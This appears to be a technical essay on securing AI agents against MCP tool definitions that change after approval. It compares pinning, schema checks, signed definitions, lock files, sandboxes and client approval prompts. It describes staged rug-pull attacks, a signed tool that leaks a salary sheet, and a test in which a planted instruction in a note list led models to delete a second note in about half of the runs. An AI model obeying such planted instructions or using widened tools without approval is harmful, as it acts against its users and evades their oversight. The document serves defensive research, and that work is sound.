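SchemaCaps required only 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule, but for different changes. The compatibility rule stopped the 617 changes that broke old calls, even if they only removed options from the agent. SchemaCaps silently accepted 323 such changes, but stopped all 412 changes that widened permissions without breaking old calls. The extra approvals are well worth requiring in a gate meant to protect permissions.

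The reversed compatibility test, which passes a new schema only if it accepts nothing that the old one rejected, needs 693 approvals, more than SchemaCaps does. Yet the test would have let through 22 changes that SchemaCaps stopped. SchemaCaps classified seven of those as widenings and could not classify the other 15.

Ameur and colleagues also checked the changes that SchemaCaps had accepted silently. They generated 55,003 calls from the new schemas, and the old schemas accepted every one. No declared default had changed or disappeared. A random sample can miss a rare exception, but this is good evidence that the low count is not due to overlooked obvious widenings.

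Pinning is safer than SchemaCaps when a provider changes behaviour and makes a harmless-looking edit at the same time. If the edit only narrows the schema, either form of pinning requires approval and SchemaCaps does not. If the edit rewrites a description instead, only full pinning requires it. The approval prompt helps only if someone then inspects the code. A maintainer who regenerates the adapter has the code and can compare the handlers under any of these rules.

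The totals cover 39 packages over 21 months, and hardly anyone uses all of them. For the third-party servers, full pinning required an average of 8.3 approvals per upgrade, and SchemaCaps required 2.7. The count also treats each tool separately, so the release that added file paths to 37 tools generated 37 approval requests, which a client could combine into one prompt. Ameur and colleagues did not measure how many of the 645 approvals users would consider unnecessary.

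### Staged attacks and real upgrades

Ameur and colleagues enforce these rules with a proxy, a program that sits between the client and a local MCP server. When the server offers a changed tool, the proxy applies the chosen rule. If the tool needs approval, the proxy hides it from the model and refuses calls to it. The proxy also checks the arguments of every call against the approved schema and records its decisions in a signed log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which makes later edits or deletions detectable.

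They tested the proxy with their staged `send_report` attack and three others. In the first of those three, the server allowed a tool to deploy to more environments. In the second, it opened a schema so that the agent could use an undeclared field. In the third, it opened a schema and then declared the field in a later release. All four attacks succeeded under both the accept-all policy and the compatibility rule. Pinning blocked all four, as did SchemaCaps without labels.

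Both rules also required approval for a harmless new `priority` argument. SchemaCaps accepted it without approval once the client's own records marked it as harmless. When SchemaCaps instead used field names to guess which arguments carried authority, it missed the deployment attack because `env` matched none of its patterns. No rule caught a change in a tool's behaviour when its schema stayed the same.

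The compatibility rule had accepted all six real upgrades in the replay, but pinning and SchemaCaps stopped every one. Ameur and colleagues did not run the servers, so the replay tests the gate's decision but not what an agent would have done with the new arguments.

The proxy adds about 0.47 milliseconds to each call. Deciding about a changed tool took a median of 22 milliseconds, but 1% of decisions took 2.6 seconds or more, and the slowest took 10.5 seconds. Most of that time is spent randomly searching for values that the old schema would reject. The prototype holds other calls while it decides. This delay would annoy users if they noticed it often, but the prototype needs only one decision for each changed tool and schema.

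### What a signed version proves

ETDI, Bhatt and colleagues' proposal for signing tool definitions, requires approval for every new version. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's description, schema, version number and required permissions, including OAuth scopes. A user would be able to see that the invoice adapter had moved from `invoices.draft` to `invoices.write`, which a standard MCP definition would not show.

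When the client receives a definition, it checks the signature and then looks up the version the user last approved. It prompts the user if the version is new, or if the content has changed but the version number hasn't. If the server offers an older version, local policy determines whether the client allows it, shows a warning or blocks it. In an extended form of ETDI, the access token also specifies the tool version and scopes it covers, much like the limited credential in step 6 of the gate.

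The signed definition can also include a hash of the API specification. This helps with regeneration because any change to the specification then requires a new version and a fresh approval, even if the tool's description and schema stay the same. Even a spelling correction would trigger an approval prompt, but the new emails from `getInvoice` would not, because the vendor never added them to the specification.

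Bhatt and colleagues published pseudocode and a demonstration of ETDI but no measurements. It probably requires about as many approvals as full pinning. It also relies on the provider to issue a new version when the tool's behaviour changes. In their wallpaper program example, the provider changes the server's code but keeps the version number. The signed definition could stay the same, so the client would not detect the change.

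A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this content. It protects users from impostors and from changes in transit, but it doesn't show that an update is safe. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a signed tool that extracts text from documents. The tool did its advertised job, but it also kept a salary sheet from an earlier call. When the agent later asked it to process an invoice, it added the salary sheet to its request to the text-recognition service. The signature remained valid because it covered the hidden code too.

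### Lock files for tool definitions

Some open-source tools already implement parts of a gate. They record MCP tool definitions much as a lock file records the exact version of each package a program uses.

mcp-warden starts the MCP server, records its declared tools and writes them to a file called `warden.lock` along with the name of the person who approved them. Whenever a developer proposes a change to their project, an automated check starts the server again and compares the tools with the file. Any difference makes the check fail. According to mcp-warden's *What is an MCP rug pull?*, a person should then review the difference before recording a new baseline.

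The tool also classifies each change, such as a required argument becoming optional, a list of permitted values growing, or an object now accepting undeclared fields, and gives it a severity. This makes reviews easier but doesn't reduce their number, because even a harmless change fails the check.

For the invoice API, mcp-warden should report the two new tools and the changed schema of `createDraft`. It would miss the emails and the broader scope, which isn't in the tool definitions. mcp-warden's *The MCP Lock Format* states that a match shows only that the declared tools are identical, not that the server is safe. Version 1 also works only with local servers, so it cannot check a hosted adapter that the provider changes.

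An optional check before each commit is more lenient. If the server fails to start, the check prints a warning and lets the commit proceed unless the developer has turned on strict mode. The gate should not depend on that setting, because no comparison happens when the server cannot start.

mcpseal uses plain pinning. It stores a hash of each tool's name, description and input schema, and its proxy blocks a tool as soon as the hash changes. A user can then approve the new definition with a single command. The documentation describes a command for comparing the old and new descriptions, but it doesn't mention a similar comparison of schemas, which a reviewer would need to spot an argument such as `shell`.

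Ordinary releases can trigger many of these alerts. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* suggests sending a changed definition to a re-approval queue if the server's version number has also changed, and alerting the security team if it hasn't. That seems sensible for regenerated adapters, which should normally arrive as numbered releases. But an attacker can also publish a numbered release, so someone should review every changed definition, and the version number should determine only who that is.

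### Limits outside the adapter

A gate can fail, so it helps to have limits that apply whatever the adapter's code does. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses. The container should not inherit credentials from the host computer, so that a regenerated local adapter cannot pick up secrets the user has stored there.

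*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each unmodified server in a container, where it can reach only what both its permission manifest and the user allow. The manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files, running commands or using the network, and the user then approves specific folders, settings and web addresses.

An AI model can write the first draft of the manifest from the server's code. Bühler and colleagues compared such drafts with human-written manifests for 48 servers, and they matched on 96.5% of the individual capabilities. Most of the errors were omissions, which block something the server needs instead of granting too much. The team also sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers. Seventeen confirmed theirs as correct and four rejected theirs, but most never replied.

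AgentBound stopped the nine test attacks that needed files, commands or addresses outside the approved limits. In one, a Google Maps server's code secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's. If a reordered API specification made the generator mistakenly choose a different base URL during regeneration, the container would block the requests in the same way, before the adapter could send its credentials there.

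This protection depends on keeping the approved list of addresses separate from the new release. Bühler and colleagues expect developers to distribute the manifest with the server, and developers can include fixed addresses in it. An update could therefore include a broader manifest, so a gate should compare that file too.

The container delays server startup by up to a few hundred milliseconds. After that, it added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and 0.29 on Linux.

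AgentBound cannot stop an adapter from misusing something it is allowed to reach. It failed to prevent an attack on a database that the server needed for its normal work. It also would not have stopped `postmark-mcp` from sending hidden copies of emails, because those went through Postmark's own API.

Aun and colleagues measured the same weakness in outbound allowlists, which name the hosts a program may contact. They generated 91 malicious tool variants. An allowlist stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's host but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host.

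Their alternative is to limit the data the tool's code can see. For each call, the system starts fresh copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data its destinations may receive. A copy that contacts the text-recognition service would get the invoice but not the salary sheet. The system discards each copy after the call so the copy can't save anything for later. Aun and colleagues detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, while the other defences they tested allowed disclosure in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. A call that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The method controls where data goes, but it doesn't prevent a harmful command to a permitted service.

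None of the new abilities in version 2 of the invoice API requires the adapter to contact a new host. Requests to send and delete invoices go to the same address as requests to read them. The invoice service itself sends the `webhook_url` traffic, so that traffic doesn't pass through a firewall around the adapter.

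## Who asks again when a tool changes

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in tool definitions, notes that the protocol does not require a client to ask the user again when a tool changes. Whether the client asks therefore depends on the product.

### Eight products and a widened tool

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP products as they stood on 30 September 2026. Three were software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building clients. Four were applications, and one was a security scanner.

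The researchers built a test server with a tool called `read_file`. Partway through a session, the server removed a sandbox restriction from the tool and added a `webhookUrl` argument. It kept the tool's name and description and sent the standard change notice. The test client then fetched the tool list again and called the tool with a value that only the new schema accepted.

Ameur and colleagues ran four of the products, read the source code of VS Code, and relied on documentation for the other three:

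| Product | Evidence | Response to a wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Run | Sends the wider call; reports the change only to developers who opted in |
| MCP Python SDK | Run | Sends the wider call; reports the change only to developers who opted in |
| Vercel AI SDK | Run | Sends the wider call; an optional check reports that the tool changed |
| mcp-scan, a scanner | Run | Gives no warning |
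| VS Code | Source code | Keeps earlier approvals, because it identifies a tool by its name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Unknown |
| Cursor | Documentation | Unknown |

The researchers could determine the behavior of six products, and none of them asked for approval of the wider tool. Claude Desktop and Cursor are closed products, so they may have undocumented checks, besides the one Cursor applies to its configuration file.

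mcp-scan became less strict in version 0.4.6, which removed the stored hash of each tool's description. Earlier versions could use the hash to report rewritten descriptions, but it didn't cover the input schema, so they didn't detect new arguments.

Vercel's check comes closest to what a version gate needs, but the developer has to turn it on, and it doesn't distinguish a narrower schema from a wider one. All these results apply to particular versions, and products may have added or removed checks since September.

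### Prompts before each call

An application that ignores changes to a tool may still ask the user before each call. The user then has a chance to refuse a call to the widened `read_file`, unless they previously told the application to stop asking about that tool.

Most open-source software doesn't ask for approval before ordinary MCP calls. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the default settings of 41 popular applications and SDKs. Sixteen of the 25 applications and all 16 SDKs have no approval step. Seven applications, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, prompt before ordinary calls. Codex CLI decides from the tool's labels, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model. An AI coding agent did the tracing, and a second agent from another vendor repeated it for 20 products and reached the same result each time.

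Codex CLI normally skips the approval prompt for a tool labeled read-only and not destructive, and VS Code skips it for any tool labeled read-only. A regenerated adapter that mislabels a tool could therefore remove a prompt the user used to get.

A server can also request confirmation from the user through the client, but few do. Yao and colleagues estimated from a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official registry that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation. Some servers that do request confirmation proceed without it when the client can't relay the request. One database server can delete an entire database this way.

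Yao and colleagues then paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry sample, no person had to approve the call. The share fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, which they could judge only from documentation.

They also tested what happens without a prompt. A user asked an agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. Across four SDKs, four of the five low-cost models they tried deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs. The fifth never did. If a regeneration adds a deletion tool to an adapter in such a setup, an attacker could use it straight away.

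### When an ordinary app asks for more

Browsers, phones and developer platforms have dealt with growing permissions for much longer. They differ mainly in what happens before somebody answers:

| Platform | Until somebody agrees | Who decides | What raises no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome extensions | Chrome disables the extension | The user | A permission with no warning, or one that an accepted warning already covers |
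| Android apps | The app runs without the new permission | The user | A permission in a group the user has already allowed, or one Android considers low risk |
| GitHub Apps | The app keeps its old permissions | The owner of the account or organisation | New behavior within the old permissions |
| Microsoft Entra applications (organisation-wide consent) | The existing grant stays as it was | An Entra administrator | New behavior within the old permissions |

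According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, when an update to a Chrome extension adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, says Chrome decides whether an update gives an extension more power by comparing the warning messages for the old and new permissions, not the permissions themselves. An extension that can read a user's history can also work out their most visited sites, so Chrome shows one warning for both.

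Replying to Lobanov (2025) in *Extension new permissions*, Oliver Dunk confirmed that Chrome doesn't prompt users about a new permission if they have already accepted a broader one. Chrome also doesn't prompt for new permissions that have no warning. A reply in *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update*, a discussion among extension developers, gives the alarms permission as an example.

Chrome also keeps old approvals. If version 1 of an extension requires a permission and version 2 drops it, Chromium still counts the permission as granted, so version 3 could presumably restore it without asking the user. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* confirms that an extension also stays enabled when it starts requiring an optional permission that the user once allowed. An adapter gate could do the same by comparing each new version with everything the user has ever approved. That would save some prompts,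 but a deletion tool that a maintainer removed could return months later without anyone being notified.

Android apps request sensitive permissions while they run, so an update can be installed before the user approves any new ones. If the user refuses a permission, only the feature that needs it stops working. Android groups related permissions, and once the user has allowed one permission in a group, the system can grant another from the same group without a new dialog. For example, an app that is allowed to read the user's contacts can gain permission to edit them. Android also grants low-risk permissions, such as internet access, without asking the user.

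GitHub Apps are programs that act on a customer's code repositories. When a developer adds repository or organisation permissions, GitHub emails the account owners, and the new permissions take effect on an account only after an owner approves them. If an owner declines, the app keeps its current permissions, though GitHub warns that it may not work as expected. If the developer adds only permissions for users' personal accounts, GitHub sends no notice, and the app has to prompt each user to authorise it again.

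Microsoft Entra manages logins and permissions for organisations. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes the approval process for ChatGPT's Outlook, Teams and SharePoint apps. An administrator of the ChatGPT workspace chooses which optional permissions to request. Microsoft's confirmation screen has no checkbox for each permission, so an Entra administrator, often someone else, must then accept the whole request or cancel it and leave everything unchanged.

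That request can include permissions for actions marked "Upcoming", which ChatGPT doesn't offer yet. So the Entra administrator may approve a permission well before any agent can use it, and Microsoft has no reason to ask again when ChatGPT adds the action. The remaining check is ChatGPT's setting for new actions.

### Changed tools in ChatGPT

ChatGPT treats a server that a company connects for its own staff differently from one in the public directory. For a company's own server, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. Later changes don't reach staff until an administrator reviews and publishes them. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, new actions are off by default, and the administrator sees changes to existing actions as a diff.

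Suppose a company has connected a hosted version of the invented invoice adapter, and the vendor regenerates it for version 2. ChatGPT won't offer `sendInvoice`, `deleteInvoice` or the `webhook_url` argument until an administrator publishes them. But the snapshot holds only definitions, and calls still go to the vendor's live server. Creating a draft without `notify` could therefore email the customer immediately under the new default, and every call to `getInvoice` could also send an email.

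Administrators get no notice that an update is waiting. If the live server no longer accepts the old calls, staff get an error with no suggestion to refresh the tools. A forum reply to Shay-NoodleSeed, in *MCP App updates / notification*, acknowledges this as a known limitation. It is safe for permissions, because the old tool list stays in place until the administrator publishes the update, but the first sign of a change may be a broken tool. An administrator who wants to get staff working again may then publish the update without studying the diff.

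For many apps in a ChatGPT workspace, administrators can also choose in advance whether to enable all new actions, only new read actions, or none. OpenAI recently moved the actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the Google Drive app. These actions are on by default on the Business plan, but on the Enterprise and Edu plans they stay off until an administrator enables them. On all three plans, the organisation's Google administrator may first have to authorise wider scopes.

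In the public directory, OpenAI decides whether a changed tool goes live. It scans a plugin's server every day after the plugin is first published, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. In an example from its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a developer adds `create_note`, gives `search` a new `folder` argument and deletes `archive_note`. The deleted tool disappears at the next scan. The new tool appears once it passes automated checks, and the old definition of `search` stays live until the new one passes. The process has no step in which users or their administrators approve the change.

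These checks protect users from tools that break OpenAI's rules or carry misleading labels, but they don't establish whether a particular user wants the extra authority. A `webhook_url` that works exactly as described might well pass.

OpenAI is stricter about changes to a server's address. A developer who moves the server to a different host has to submit a new plugin, so an approved plugin can't start sending its calls to another company's machine unnoticed. But as with a company's own server, OpenAI keeps no copy of the code, and a change in the handler takes effect before any scan.

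OpenAI seems to have loosened its review rule for public plugins. A reply to jbrodriguez in the forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* told developers to submit a new version for review even for a changed tool description. OpenAI's current documentation says developers don't need to do this for tool updates.

Developers who connect a server directly to ChatGPT for testing must press Refresh to load changed definitions, according to OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin*. Since June 2026, users have been able to choose whether apps ask every time, before making changes, or only before important changes, as OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* explains. The last option lets a changed tool do the most without approval, because ChatGPT asks only when it recognises a call as important.

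### Changed tools in Claude

Anthropic automatically scans a server before listing it in Claude's directory of connectors, and reviewers test each tool on the servers it labels as verified. Developers can then add, change or remove tools by deploying new code, without resubmitting the server. A reviewer must approve changes to the tool names on the directory page, but the changed tools can go live without that approval.

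An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also stated that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools at the next connection. Anthropic has since removed both statements. It may have done so because it now re-reviews listed servers, or only to shorten the page.

Plugins, which are packages of files, are checked more closely than connectors. The directory scans every new commit and keeps serving the last published version until a newer one passes. Anthropic can do this because it distributes the files itself, whereas a connector's code runs on the developer's machines.

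The prompt before a call is therefore the user's protection against a changed connector. Anthropic lets people set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and the owner of a company account can set limits that members can't override. Anthropic doesn't specify in that guide what happens to an "Always allow" setting when the tool later accepts a new argument. If the setting follows the tool's name, as permission rules do in Claude Code, the wider tool would run without a prompt.

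Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers that runs agents on Anthropic's computers, has a more cautious default. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, it asks before every call to an MCP tool so that tools added later don't run without approval. If a developer turns off these prompts for an entire server, any tool added to that server afterward will run without approval.

If a provider moves its server to a new address and updates the directory listing, Anthropic keeps Claude's existing connections on the old address. To use the new one, the user has to remove the connector, add it again and sign in.

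### Whether people read the question

All these arrangements depend on somebody considering the request, and older research suggests that many people don't. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the permission screens that Android then showed users before they installed an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions, and 3% of those surveyed online answered all three questions about the permissions correctly.

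However, people ignore some warnings more than others. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt measured responses to more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, and Firefox users about 33%. The browsers had different users as well as different warnings, but the gap suggests that a warning's design can make a large difference.

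Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. The prompts also concern single actions, such as running a command, and people might look harder at a rarer question about a changed tool. Still, someone who has just approved many harmless requests in a row is poorly prepared to notice one with an unfamiliar argument.

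Developers can also lose users by asking. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that added access to browser settings such as those for cookies, the microphone and the camera. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the change. Over a few days the extension lost 50,000 users, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. Some users were alarmed enough to complain, so at least some people read such requests.

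That experience gives developers a reason to request broad permissions at first installation, when users expect to be asked, and never ask again. Adapter maintainers have the same incentive.

### Asking on every change or only on some

Shen and colleagues recommend storing hashes of approved tools and requiring explicit approval for every version change, because neither the client nor the user can tell in advance which changes are harmless. An attacker can also force clients back to an old version with a known flaw. But if a server loads part of its code from elsewhere while it runs, that code can change without a new version, so the user may not be asked to approve the change.

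The argument against pinning whole definitions is that, on existing tools, it produces about three times as many questions as SchemaCaps does. Ameur and colleagues concede that even their lower number could lead people to approve without looking, though they haven't tested this with users. Asking about more calls has a similar drawback. Yao and colleagues calculated that if applications prompted for every tool not labeled as safe, destructive tools would run unapproved in 5.4% of pairs instead of 60.7%. But among tools that the researchers had flagged and then judged harmless, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

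One way to ask fewer questions is to ask only when authority grows, as Chrome tries to do. How well this works depends on how accurate the test for growth is. Chrome has a fixed list of permissions with a warning written for each, but every MCP server defines its own arguments, and nobody has written warnings for them.

Showing a diff makes each question easier to answer. ChatGPT shows administrators one, though OpenAI hasn't published how often they reject a change. A diff of definitions may falsely reassure a reviewer who doesn't know that it leaves out the handler.

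When the question goes to an administrator, fewer people have to answer it, and they are more likely to know what a scope permits. But one hasty approval then applies to the entire organisation. Entra's all-or-nothing screen makes this worse, because an administrator who objects to one permission has to either accept them all or cancel and change the request.

A policy can decide routine permission requests without a person. Claude Managed Agents has an optional mode in which Anthropic's server evaluates each call, runs those it classifies as safe, refuses those it classifies as high-risk, and asks the developer about the rest. Because this check examines the call's actual arguments, it could stop a suspicious `webhook_url` even if nobody noticed when that argument was added. It couldn't stop an email that the handler sends on its own, since that email isn't part of the arguments.

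The consequences of leaving a permission request unanswered may matter as much as who answers it. Chrome users must accept the new permission or lose the extension, which pushes them to agree. GitHub customers can ignore the request and keep working with the old permissions. A gate for regenerated adapters can offer the same option as GitHub as long as the old adapter still works with the service, so a maintainer would do well to regenerate before the vendor switches off the old API.
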